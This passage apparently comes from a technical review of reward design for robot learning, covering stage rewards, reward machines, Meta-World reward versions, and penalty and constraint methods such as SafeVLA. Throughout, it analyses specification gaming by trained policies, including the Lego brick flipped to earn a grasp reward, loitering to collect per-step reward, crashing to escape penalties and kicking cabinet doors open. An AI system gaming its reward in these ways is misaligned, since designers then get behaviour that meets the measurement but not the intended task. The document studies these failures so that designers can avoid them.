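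One alternative is to reward exploration, for example with 0.1 points for every square metre of floor the robot sees for the first time. The robot can't earn this bonus twice for the same floor, so the bonus doesn't encourage loops. But in a home of 100 square metres it adds up to 10 points, four times the largest possible final reward under *DD-PPO*. A robot that had already found the refrigerator would earn more by touring the rest of the home before stopping, so the designer has to keep the bonus small or phase it out. A success-only reward avoids both distortions, but the robot again learns nothing before its first success.

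A robot trained with a progress reward can still learn to explore. The policy of Milikic and colleagues receives an estimate of the distance to the goal but not its direction, and it learned to stop and turn through a full circle, comparing the estimates in different directions before setting off. These turns bring no progress and incur step penalties, so the policy must have learned that they lead to more reward later. On a physical robot, with every goal out of view at the start, it succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. A rival system that learned directly from images succeeded in 15, although it had done better in simulation. Most of the policy's remaining failures in simulation came from running out of time while exploring.

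Li and colleagues measured how much each part of their reward contributed. They tested route-following in unfamiliar buildings, starting from an agent that had already learned by imitation.

| Reward | Success rate | SPL × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.4% | 70.0 |
| Closeness of the final stop only | 80.1% | 71.1 |
| Final stop and detour penalty | 81.0% | 71.9 |
| Final stop and progress weighting | 81.3% | 71.9 |
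| All three | 81.9% | 72.7 |

Progress weighting helped, but it added less than one point of SPL to the simplest reward, about as much as the detour penalty did. In another comparison, supervised training on instructions where every attempt in a group had failed added 0.6 points, so the choice of reward was not clearly more important than other details of training. The small differences make sense for an agent that usually succeeds, because a reward for the final position already separates its good attempts from its bad ones. An agent trained from scratch needs the guidance of progress rewards far more, as *GridToPix* showed when agents rewarded only for success failed.

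The instructions in that test describe the route, so the agent has little searching to do. Li and colleagues also used REVERIE, a benchmark closer to object search, in which the instructions name a target room and object. Training with the full reward raised success on REVERIE from 57.0% to 58.9%.

They then tested recovery from mistakes on the route-following task by forcing the agent to take its least favoured action on each of the first three moves. The SPL of the imitation-trained agent fell from 70.0 to 47.8, and that of the agent with reinforcement learning fell from 72.7 to 62.7. Their success rates were almost the same, at 74.2% and 75.4%, so the main benefit of reinforcement learning was a much shorter route after a wrong turn.

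## Rewarding the stages of a manipulation task

Rewarding a robot for getting closer to the goal works from the first move in navigation, but it is little use when an arm has to move an object. If the task is to move a mug from a counter to a table, the mug gets no closer to the table while the gripper is still reaching for it. Designers therefore also reward the stages of the task, usually reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Language models that write reward code divide tasks in a similar way. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, the reward for a button-pressing task has reach, press and centre terms.

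Each stage has its own measurement. For reaching in PickCube, ManiSkill uses a reward of 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance from gripper to cube in metres. The reward is 0.01 at 50 cm, 0.54 at 10 cm and 1 at zero distance. The reward for grasping is usually either given in full or not at all, while the reward for lifting depends on the object's height and the reward for placing depends on the object's distance from the goal.

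The designer then has to combine the rewards for the stages. One way is to add them, so that on every step the robot gets the sum of the terms that currently apply. Another is to reward only the highest stage reached, so that a robot holding an object gets the grasping reward but no longer the reaching reward. A third is to reward each stage once, on the step when the robot first completes it, as with the grasp bonus in the mug errand.

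### Holding the cube or lifting it

The Lift task in robosuite, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, adds together the rewards for its stages. On each step the arm gets between 0 and 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 if it is grasping the cube, and 1 if it has lifted it. The program divides the sum by 2.25 so that the maximum reward per step is 1. The figures below leave out this division because it doesn't affect which policy scores higher.

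Every episode lasts for the number of steps the user has set, even if the arm lifts the cube early. The default is 1,000, and an example set-up in robosuite's documentation uses 200, at 20 steps per second. Suppose two arms grasp the cube with 160 steps left. One holds it on the table until the episode ends. The other takes ten steps to raise it and then keeps it in the air. The table shows the reward each arm receives from the grasp onwards.

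| What the arm does | Stages added, episode runs on | Stages added, success ends the episode | Each stage paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the cube on the table | 200 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Lifts the cube after ten steps | 350 | 14.75 | 1.25 |

Under robosuite's own rule, lifting the cube is clearly better than gripping it and leaving it in place. If success ends the episode, the same reward function gives more than 13 times as much for gripping as for lifting. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap, but gripping still earns about 100, compared with 14 for lifting. This is the loitering problem from navigation, and by the same formula the reward for finishing would have to exceed 125 in a very long episode to make lifting better.

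Simulators differ on whether success ends an episode. In the lifting task of DexSuite, another library, an episode lasts up to 600 steps but ends as soon as the cube is at the target height and within 5 cm of the target horizontally. A designer who copied robosuite's reward into that task unchanged would train the arm not to finish, because finishing would stop it from collecting more reward.

A large final bonus can make finishing the task worth more than stopping partway. The SAPIEN simulator's tutorial *Basic Manipulation* adds 100 points when the episode is done. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, that is barely more than an arm could earn by hovering at the cube forever, and it could earn even more by raising the cube part of the way.

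Making every step's reward negative also works. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) reprints ManiSkill's hand-written reward for opening a cabinet door, whose terms add up to −1.5 at best. If success ends the episode, the arm loses the fewest points by finishing quickly. But it could also limit its losses by failing quickly if failure ends the episode too. In DexSuite's task, an episode ends as a failure when the gripper leaves the workspace, so a negative reward there could teach the arm to leave.

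Paying for each stage once gives the same ranking under either rule, because the arm can't collect more by waiting.

### Letting go

Adding stages causes another problem when the robot has to release the object, because it then loses the grasping reward. Rewarding only the highest stage reduces this problem. In robosuite's PickPlace task, where the arm moves objects into bins, the stages have these values:

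| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Reaching for the object | 0 to 0.1 |
| Grasping it | 0.35 |
| Lifting it | 0.35 to 0.5 |
| Holding it over the bin | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Object in the bin | 1 |

The arm gets only the largest value that applies, and an object in the right bin always earns 1.

The reward still dips when the arm releases the object. A 20 cm fall takes about four steps, during which the reward drops from 0.7 to 0.1 or less. Compared with holding on, the arm loses at least 2.4 points and then gains 0.3 per step, so it takes about eight more steps to recover the loss. With γ = 0.99, letting go gives a clearly higher return. With γ = 0.8, the value Mu and colleagues use in their experiments, the discounted loss is about 1.8 points and the later gains add up to only 0.6, so holding the object over the bin forever is better than dropping it in.

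### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) encountered the release problem and a stranger one. They trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps (7.5 seconds), and the policy received the exact positions of both bricks.

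With a success-only reward, the arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack a brick that started in its gripper, but it never learned the whole task. The researchers therefore added a reward for grasping, which they gave when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table because they reasoned that this was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

In one version, the program mistakenly measured the brick's height from its underside. Turning the brick upside down raises the underside, so the arm flipped the brick and earned the grasping reward without picking it up.

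*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the case well known and describes the arm as being rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader of the copy on the forum LessWrong asked why the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. Krakovna replied that the arm received a fixed reward for having the bottom face above 3 cm. Extra height earned nothing, and flipping the brick was the easiest way to pass the threshold.

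The mistake was to treat the height, which the simulator reported correctly, as proof of a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller definition of stacking would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Another option is to test the grasp itself, as Mu and colleagues do by counting a grasp only when both of the robot's fingers touch the object and press on it.

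Some designers combine height with a second condition. In MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, the lifting reward has a weight of 30, compared with 1.5 for approaching the cube. The robot gets the lifting reward only if the cube is above 4 cm and the gripper is within 5 cm of it, so it gets no lifting reward for tossing the cube away. The distance condition might not have prevented the flipped brick, since a gripper can stay next to a brick it has just turned over.

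Popov and colleagues describe two more failures. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The measurements were correct in both cases, but a reward for an early stage is the same for every way of completing that stage, including ways that make the next stage harder.

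The reward that finally worked had five parts:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gripper approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the distance shrinks |
| Gripper at the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick held and approaching the second | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the distance shrinks |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

When Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for grasping one brick and stacking it on another, it slowly learned to grasp but didn't learn to stack. Adding a reward for reaching the first brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when it also got more reward for bringing the first brick closer to the second. The trained policy then succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

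These values also rely on the episode continuing after the brick is stacked. An arm that holds the brick just above the other for all 150 steps gets at most 75 points, while one that stacks it with 100 steps left gets at least 100. If stacking ended the episode, the final stage would add only 1 point, and holding the brick would again earn more than stacking it.

Popov and colleagues also trained agents without stage rewards by starting each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Some episodes therefore began just before success. With a reward only for success, all ten agents learned the full task within a million steps, whereas training with stage rewards and ordinary starts took up to ten million. The method has no grasping reward for the agent to exploit, but it needs a controller or a person who can already stack the bricks.

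### One benchmark with two sets of rewards

Stage rewards can also distort comparisons between training methods. Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for one simulated arm, such as picking up objects, closing doors and opening drawers. Its developers replaced the original reward functions (V1) with a new set (V2), and some researchers continued to compare results from one set with results from the other. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) re-ran several methods with both sets.

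V1 began as a reward for one task, moving an object past a wall. The gripper had to move above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal and then descend again. The developers adapted the reward to other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, policies trained on the resulting reward did not succeed often, however long they were trained.

V2 has a mostly separate reward for each task, built from conditions such as "the gripper is near the object". Each condition has a value between 0 and 1, and 1 means the arm has met it. When a task requires two conditions together, V2 combines their values, a and b, using the Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab). If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the product is 0.1, whereas adding them would give 1.1. An arm therefore can't make up for failing one condition by fully meeting another.

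The next table shows success rates for three methods that train a single policy on ten Meta-World tasks. The published figures come from a 2024 paper by Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo, who introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published | Re-run with V1 | Re-run with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published comparison, MOORE came first and Soft Modularization last, 17 points behind. But Soft Modularization had been trained on the V1 reward and the other two methods on V2. When all three train on the same reward, Soft Modularization comes first with either version, though its lead over MOORE with V2 is only 1.7 points. The order on all 50 tasks is less clear because McLean and colleagues report two figures for MOORE with V2, 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another, compared with 65.8% for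 Soft Modularization.

McLean and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two versions to reward scale. The success test does not account for the difference. In the pick-and-place task, a successful step earns about 1,200 under V1 and 10 under V2. V1's scale also varies widely between tasks, which makes it hard for one network to estimate the returns of all of them. The effect also depends on the training method. MAML, which learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with both versions. RL², which has the same aim but receives past rewards as an input, did much worse with V1. A Meta-World success rate therefore reflects both the training method and the reward function, so it is hard to judge the method from that rate if the reward version isn't reported.

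### Keeping track of the stage

To reward each stage only once, the reward program has to store what the robot has already done. V1 also stored a record that the gripper had closed. If the policy doesn't have access to the same record, two identical scenes can earn different rewards, and the policy can't detect why. V2 avoids this by making every reward depend only on the current situation.

A *reward machine* makes the memory explicit. It consists of a few machine states, one for each situation the task can be in, and rules for moving between them. The rules refer to yes-or-no facts about the scene, called propositions, such as "the gripper is holding the mug". On every step, a *labelling function* determines which propositions are true. If a rule applies, the machine moves to its next state and outputs the reward attached to that rule. The policy also receives the machine state as input,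 so its actions can depend on the current stage.

The grasp and delivery rewards of the mug errand could form this reward machine:

| Machine state | What happens | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet grasped | Robot lifts the mug | Holding | 2 |
| Holding | Mug stands on the table, released | Finished | 10 |
| Holding | Robot drops the mug | Dropped | 0 |
| Dropped | Robot lifts the mug again | Holding | 0 |

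The separate "dropped" state prevents the robot from earning the grasp bonus twice. If dropping the mug returned the machine to "not yet grasped", the robot could earn 2 points every time it dropped the mug and picked it up again. A designer can find this kind of mistake by checking the table for loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. Such loops are much harder to find in a long reward program.

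Tracking the stage of a task doesn't help a robot that never completes the first stage. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) built a Meta-World scene with two drawers and three boxes. In one task, the arm earned 1 point for picking up the red box, then the blue one, then the green one. With only the reward machine, it scored 0, because random movement almost never lifts a box. It also scored 0 with potential-based shaping that depended only on the machine state. When the potential also included estimates of how close the arm was to making each proposition true, the arm averaged 1.00 over five runs. The same method averaged 0.61 on a task where the arm had to find the green box, which could be in a closed drawer, and lift it.

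Both the estimates and the labelling function came from 350 recordings of a person operating the robot, none of which involved more than one box. The reward was therefore not fully environment-grounded, since a trained network classified whether the arm had lifted a box. Li, Klassen and colleagues also used the same recordings to train a network to predict the reward for each whole task. Policies trained on those predictions earned high predicted rewards but scored 0 on all three tasks in the drawer scene. Learning each proposition separately worked far better, although an error in a single proposition can still mislead the policy.

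### Learning the reward within a stage

Mu and colleagues keep exact stage tests from the simulator and learn only the guidance within each stage. Their method, DrS (dense reward learning from stages), gives the robot

R = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ)

where k is the number of the current stage and Dₖ is the output of a classifier for that stage. The classifier learns to distinguish attempts that got past stage k from attempts that didn't. Situations that are common in the more successful attempts get a higher value. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, stage 1 is worth 0.67 to 1.33 and stage 2 is worth 1.67 to 2.33, so a later stage always earns more than an earlier one.

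The aim is to learn a reward on some objects and reuse it to train new policies on others. In simulation, Mu and colleagues learned a pick-and-place reward on 74 objects and reused it on about 1,600. They also learned a tap-turning reward on 10 taps and reused it on 50. On both tasks, policies trained with the learned reward did about as well as those trained with a hand-written one. On cabinet doors, the learned reward worked better than using the stage number alone as the reward, but the paper doesn't report that it matched the hand-written reward.

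Further tests on the pick-and-place task showed which choices mattered:

- Adding up the classifiers for all the stages worked much worse than using only the current stage's classifier.
- Two stages instead of three still worked, but training took longer. With one stage, the learned reward failed to train policies on new objects.
- Changing the distance at which an object counted as "placed" for the stage test from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm made little difference. The success test itself stayed the same.

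The last result suggests that stage boundaries can be rough as long as the success test is exact.

DrS also saves work. The hand-written reward for cabinet doors has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and ManiSkill's developers spent over a month on it. DrS replaces it with two yes-or-no tests: whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. However, the experiments also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per task from an agent that had already learned the task. DrS can run without demonstrations, but these results don't show how well it would do.

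### Solutions that don't follow the stages

Dividing a task into stages involves guessing how it should be done. V1's stages were based on the arm going over a wall, so going around it earned less reward even if it was quicker. V2's rewards were designed to avoid movements that were obviously a product of the reward rather than the success test, but they still include information about important intermediate situations, such as holding the object.

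A stage reward can discourage solutions that skip the stage, because they earn less reward. If the robot in the mug errand slid the mug to its destination on a tray, it would miss the 2-point grasp bonus, which equals the penalty for four steps of collision. Discounting aside, it would score lower than a robot that grasped the mug and scraped the furniture for three steps. Pushcut, the pushing behaviour that SimpleVLA-RL's policy learned with a success-only reward, would also miss the rewards for grasping and lifting.

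A stage reward can also steer training away from a solution that would earn full reward. In PickPlace, an object in the right bin earns 1 even if the arm pushed it there. But before the first success, most of the available reward is for grasping and lifting, so the arm may never try pushing.

DrS partly avoids this by letting the robot skip stages. Its code treats a stage as complete if the robot has completed a later one, so an arm that opens a door without holding the handle still gets credit for opening it. But Mu and colleagues removed all single-door cabinets from their experiments, because a robot can open them by kicking the side of the door and easily learns to do this from a reward given only for success. Their results therefore cover only cabinets where the expected stages are useful.

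A reward machine can let a robot do subtasks in more than one order, but it then needs more states. If a robot may fetch a mug and a plate in either order, the machine needs four states: neither, mug only, plate only and both. For n objects it needs 2ⁿ states, so ten objects require 1,024, compared with 11 if the order is fixed. A designer may therefore impose an order that the robot's owner doesn't care about.

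Designers can also rule out a solution deliberately. Suppose a kick opens a cabinet door after 20 steps, while a robot that uses the handle grasps it at step 50 and opens the door at step 70. If opening the door earns 10 points and γ is 0.99, the discounted reward is 8.2 for the kick and 4.9 for using the handle. A one-time bonus for grasping the handle would have to exceed 5.3 points, more than half the reward for opening the door, to make using the handle the better choice.

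## Penalties and safety limits

A designer who doesn't want the robot to kick the cabinet door can also subtract points for the kick. In that example, a penalty of about 4 points makes using the handle the better choice. If the designer later doubles the reward for opening the door, the penalty has to double too, because the robot can trade a *penalty* against reward at a fixed rate. A *constraint* limits the total amount of unwanted behavior, such as to at most one kick per hundred doors, however much reward is at stake.

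### 3,300 collisions for one success

In *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal*, Truong, Zitkovich and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the four-legged robot Spot in simulated buildings and tested it outdoors. Their reward gives 10 points for reaching the goal, plus geodesic progress, and subtracts 0.002 for every step, 0.003 for a collision and 0.3 for moving backwards. A robot that hit something on every step of a 500-step episode would lose only 1.5 points for collisions, compared with the 10 points for reaching the goal.

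In Truong and colleagues' reward, the penalty for one step backwards is as large as the penalty for 100 collisions. They raised the backward penalty to ten times the value in an earlier study, and the robot then backed up less and took more efficient paths. They kept the collision penalty small because collisions often happened while the robot was reversing, and they preferred to penalise the cause.

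Lost time also discouraged collisions. The simulator holds a colliding robot in place for one step, and with a discount factor of 0.99, that delay reduces the value of all remaining reward by 1%. If 10 points remain, the robot loses 0.1, over 30 times the explicit penalty of 0.003. But the delay only discourages collisions that slow the robot down, so a robot that knocked over a vase without losing speed would lose only 0.003.

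The policy completed nine outdoor runs on three routes without a collision. This is encouraging, but nine runs are too few to rule out a high collision rate, because a robot that collides on one run in five on average would complete nine runs without a collision 13% of the time.

### Staying still and giving up

Raising the collision penalty can prevent a robot from learning the task. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, each time step in collision subtracts 0.5, and there is no reward for progress. A half-trained robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts and averages four steps of collision per attempt. Its average reward is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, while a robot that never moves gets 0. At this collision rate, moving earns more than staying still only if the robot succeeds in more than 20% of its attempts, and a robot that has learned to stay still gets no more practice.

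The same penalty would be harmless to a fully trained robot. A robot that succeeded in 95% of attempts and spent one step in collision every two attempts would earn an average reward of 9.25 per attempt. A designer can avoid the problem by rewarding progress, starting from a policy that already succeeds fairly often, or introducing the penalty gradually.

A robot can also end an episode early to avoid further negative rewards, as when an arm leaves its workspace. If each step carries a penalty of 0.01 and a crash ends the episode without a penalty, a robot with no prospect of positive reward gets its highest return by crashing immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties total less than 1, so a crash penalty above 1 removes this incentive. Many designers set it lower. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the crash penalty is 0.1, the same as the penalty for ten steps.

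### Checking a published reward

The reward in *LCLA* (Subedi, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test case because the paper lists every constant and every rule for ending an episode. A small wheeled robot learns to drive to a piece of furniture, using exact positions. It makes 30 decisions a second for up to 15 seconds. Any measurable contact ends the episode, but the reward has no collision term.

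On every step, the robot gets a negative term that grows with distance d and a term for the angle θ between its heading and the goal:

−10 × (1 − e^(−d/5)) + 5 × (e^(cos θ) − 1)

Subedi and colleagues call the distance term a potential. But the robot receives its full value on every step instead of the change between steps, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply. For a robot standing still, away from obstacles, the two terms come out like this:

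| Position | Distance term | Heading term | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m away, facing the goal | −6.3 | +8.6 | +2.3 |
| 5 m away, side-on to the goal | −6.3 | 0 | −6.3 |
| 5 m away, facing the other way | −6.3 | −3.2 | −9.5 |
| Just over 1.5 m away, facing the goal | −2.6 | +8.6 | +6.0 |

A crash would stop the losses in the second and third rows. For example, a robot that drives sideways around a table for one second, about 5 m from its goal, loses about 190 points. If it crashed into the table, it would lose no more points. The detour is still better for a robot that can reach the goal, because it then earns 200 points for success, about 50 for progress and more for facing the goal. But a robot that hasn't yet learned that these rewards follow the detour could learn to crash instead. Starting every episode with the robot facing within 29 degrees of its goal reduces this risk.

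The penalty for being near an obstacle gives little protection here. It starts at 0.5 m and rises to 1.2 points per step at 0.3 m, but the program ignores any obstacle closer than that, so the penalty disappears.

The last row shows the loitering problem again. Success ends the episode and requires the robot to be within 1.5 m of the goal and roughly facing it. A robot that waits just outside that distance earns more than the 200-point bonus in 34 steps, or just over a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting would be worth almost 600 points over a full episode.

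Subedi and colleagues report neither behaviour. Their trained robot reached the goal in 97.7% of test episodes and collided in the other 2.3%, so it never waited until time ran out. Because the reward formula favours waiting over finishing, the good result came from how training went. One possible reason is that a robot driving towards the goal collects the bonus long before it learns that waiting yields more reward.

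### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constraint lets the designer choose an acceptable amount of cost instead of an exchange rate. The usual formulation is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the average return, J_c is the average total cost of an episode, and d is the limit. A common way to solve the problem is to maximise

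J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

where λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a number that is never negative. At any given moment λ acts as an ordinary penalty weight. The difference is that the training program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this method with GRPO to train robot arms to avoid obstacles. The cost of an attempt is the average contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, and the limit is 0.2. After each group of 16 attempts, the program updates the multiplier:

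λ ← max(0, λ + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2))

Suppose λ starts at 0 and the average cost is 0.6. Each round then adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to λ. The next table continues the example with invented costs, comparing a quick attempt that hits something with a slower one that doesn't. The quick attempt has a reward advantage of +1.5 and a cost 2 standard deviations above the group's average. The slower one has a reward advantage of +0.5 and a cost half a standard deviation below the average. The program subtracts λ times the cost figure from the reward figure.

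| Round | Average cost over the last 20 rounds | λ | Quick attempt with contact | Slower attempt without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.40 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.60 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.50 | +0.5 | +0.75 |

At first, training favours the quick attempt, but by round 40 it clearly favours the slower one. λ stops rising once the cost reaches the limit and falls when the cost drops below it, which reduces the incentive for the robot to become overcautious. Starting λ at zero also introduces the penalty gradually, so the robot is less likely to learn to stay still.

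In simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target object, *SafeDojo* completed a larger share of attempts without a collision than the best rival method, by 8.25 percentage points. When the obstacles were further away but in the arm's path, an arrangement it hadn't trained on, it was competitive with the best rival that trains without a predictive model of the environment. One network generates the video of each attempt and another predicts the contacts, so the safety costs are not measured in the environment itself.

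### Testing limits in simulated homes

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this method on a large robot policy. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned by imitation to find and fetch objects in simulated homes, and trained it for 15 to 25 million steps. The simulator reported five kinds of unsafe event: getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in tight corners, hitting obstacles the robot had seen earlier but that were now out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each event added 1 to the cost.

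One rival method, FLaRe, used reinforcement learning for task success alone. A variant, FLaRe-RS, subtracted the same costs from the reward as a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit for their own method at 20% of FLaRe's cost at the end of training. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
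|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe, no penalty | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS, fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA, limit | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Summed over the three tasks, cost was 84% lower with the limit than with FLaRe, and the average success rate was about 3 points higher. The fixed penalty in FLaRe-RS reduced cost on two tasks but also reduced success on both. This might only reflect a badly chosen weight, but Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed weights in their own method, and none that kept cost within the limit matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier.

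The limit was loose. It was set at 20% of FLaRe's violations, which on the hardest task allowed between eight and nine per attempt, and the trained robot used most of that allowance. Defining a limit relative to an unsafe robot makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether the result is safe enough for a home.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, while the robot trained with a limit averaged 2.2. It explored cautiously for a while, then often stopped moving. Stopping was the right response here, although it would be a failure on a task the robot could do.

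### Smoothness, energy and force

Designers also use penalties to control how a robot moves. Three common forms are:

- **Smoothness:** a weight times (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)², where aₜ is the motor command at step t.
- **Energy:** a weight times the power each motor uses, which is its torque multiplied by its speed.
- **Contact force:** a weight times max(0, F − F₀), where F is the measured force and F₀ is the force the designer allows.

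Squaring the change in a command between steps penalizes one sudden change more than a series of small ones with the same total. If a command jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, the smoothness term is 1. If it rises by 0.1 on each of ten steps, the terms add up to 0.1. Smoothness and energy penalties are both lowest when the robot does nothing, so a large weight on either can make it stay still, as a collision penalty can.

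Without the square, a force penalty can be the same for long, gentle contact as for a short, violent push. With F₀ at zero, pressing with 10 newtons for 300 steps gets the same total penalty as pressing with 3,000 newtons for one step. In simulation, one policy pressed a patient's arm with roughly 3,000 newtons. Squaring the force makes the penalty for the violent push 300 times as large as the penalty for the gentle contact. The allowance F₀ is useful for tasks such as wiping a table, where the robot has to press on something.

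### What a limit on average cost allows

If each step of contact adds a penalty of 1, a robot that brushes against furniture for one step in every delivery has an average penalty of 1 per delivery. A robot that makes 99 clean deliveries and pushes against a person for 100 steps in the hundredth has the same average, so both meet the same limit.

The costs in *SafeVLA* have a related weakness. A robot that knocks a knife off a table gets a cost of 1, while one that bumps a wall for eight steps gets 8. A designer could give falling knives a separate limit with its own multiplier, but training can only control events that occur during its attempts. An event that happens once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about one of every 625 rounds of 16 attempts. In the other rounds, the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls.

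Setting a strict limit also doesn't ensure that training will meet it. Lee and colleagues trained a navigation agent with PPO and a multiplier, with an expected cost limit of 0.0001 and a cost of 1 per collision. In unfamiliar buildings it still had 13.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 15.5 for ordinary PPO.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the average with a worst case. It defines a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safe distance, which is negative during a violation. A network then estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach from its current state, even if it acts as safely as possible. A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall therefore gets a negative value before it touches anything. When the estimate is well above zero, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise it uses only the safety estimate, so the robot can't trade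 safety against task reward on the same step.

Tayal and Nambi compared this method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. Its total safety cost was about 55% lower, and on average it succeeded without any violation in 50% of attempts, compared with 37% for SafeVLA. On the find-and-pick-up task, they found that SafeVLA succeeded without violations in 34% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues had reported 63.7% success on that task, but their figure included attempts with violations.

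Most of these margins came from a vision-language model that scored camera images. When Tayal and Nambi replaced them with a plain signal for collision or no collision, violations fell further in two of four environments, but so did success. With a simulated wheeled robot, for example, safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8 and success from 54% to 31%. A collision signal does not measure how close the danger is. In a simple driving task, using the exact distance to obstacles worked better than using the model's scores, with 38% success against 32% and slightly lower safety cost. These results suggest that reading the true state helps most when it shows how near the robot is to a violation.

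A policy trained with penalties still has nothing that blocks a dangerous action when it makes a mistake. *VLSA* (2025) raises this objection to safety training in general and proposes a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs. Such layers can give mathematical guarantees, but *SafeDojo* points out that they need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are hard to get in an ordinary home.

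Penalties and limits only restrain behavior that the cost function covers. If the function leaves out spilled coffee, a spill has zero cost, and raising λ has no effect. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked existing policies for events that success tests ignore, such as pressing too hard, disturbing nearby objects and nearly dropping a held object. Fifteen policies with over 90% success on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

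Defining a cost isn't enough if the robot never incurs it during training. Zhang and colleagues also trained with the same method in single rooms, without the hazards they had built into the full homes. The robot's average cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with FLaRe-RS's fixed penalty, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

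## Rewards for vision-language models that plan and point

In many newer systems, a vision-language model decides what the robot should do but doesn't control its motors. Given a picture of a kitchen and the instruction "put the mug on the table", the model might write a list of steps, the pixel coordinates of the mug's handle, or a path across the image for the mug to follow. Another program turns this answer into movement, often using a depth camera. A reward program can therefore score the answer before anything moves. Training this way takes few resources, but the score is useful only if high-scoring answers lead to good actions.

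In *Embodied-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to mark objects, free spaces, the parts of tools to hold, and paths. They used rewards because many of these tasks have more than one right answer. If the instruction is to point to an empty part of the table, thousands of pixels are correct, but a model that learns by imitation is trained on only one of them. On Where2Place, a test of pointing to free space, a model trained with GRPO was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% for a model trained to imitate stored answers from the same data.

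### What these rewards measure

Rewards for such models usually combine some of these terms:

- **Format:** whether a program can parse the answer.
- **Accuracy:** how well a point, box or path matches known geometry, such as the outline of the mug.
- **Executability:** whether the robot could carry out the answer. It can't drive to a point on a wall or pick up a plate while its only gripper holds a mug.
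- **Task progress:** whether carrying out the answer brought the task closer to completion.

A program can score a response's format without a reference answer and its accuracy with only a stored one. Measuring task progress requires running the action in a simulator or on a robot. A program can check whether an action is executable by running it or by comparing it with a stored map of the scene.

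For most tasks, Yuan and colleagues score format and accuracy. In their appendix, the reward for pointing to free space is 0.1 for format, 0.6 for a point inside the correct region and up to 0.3 for closeness to the region's centre. (The main text gives 0.7 and 0.2 for the last two.) The closeness term guides a model that still misses the region, but a point outside the region always scores lower than one inside (at most 0.4 versus at least 0.7 with the appendix weights). An answer that the program can't parse scores 0.

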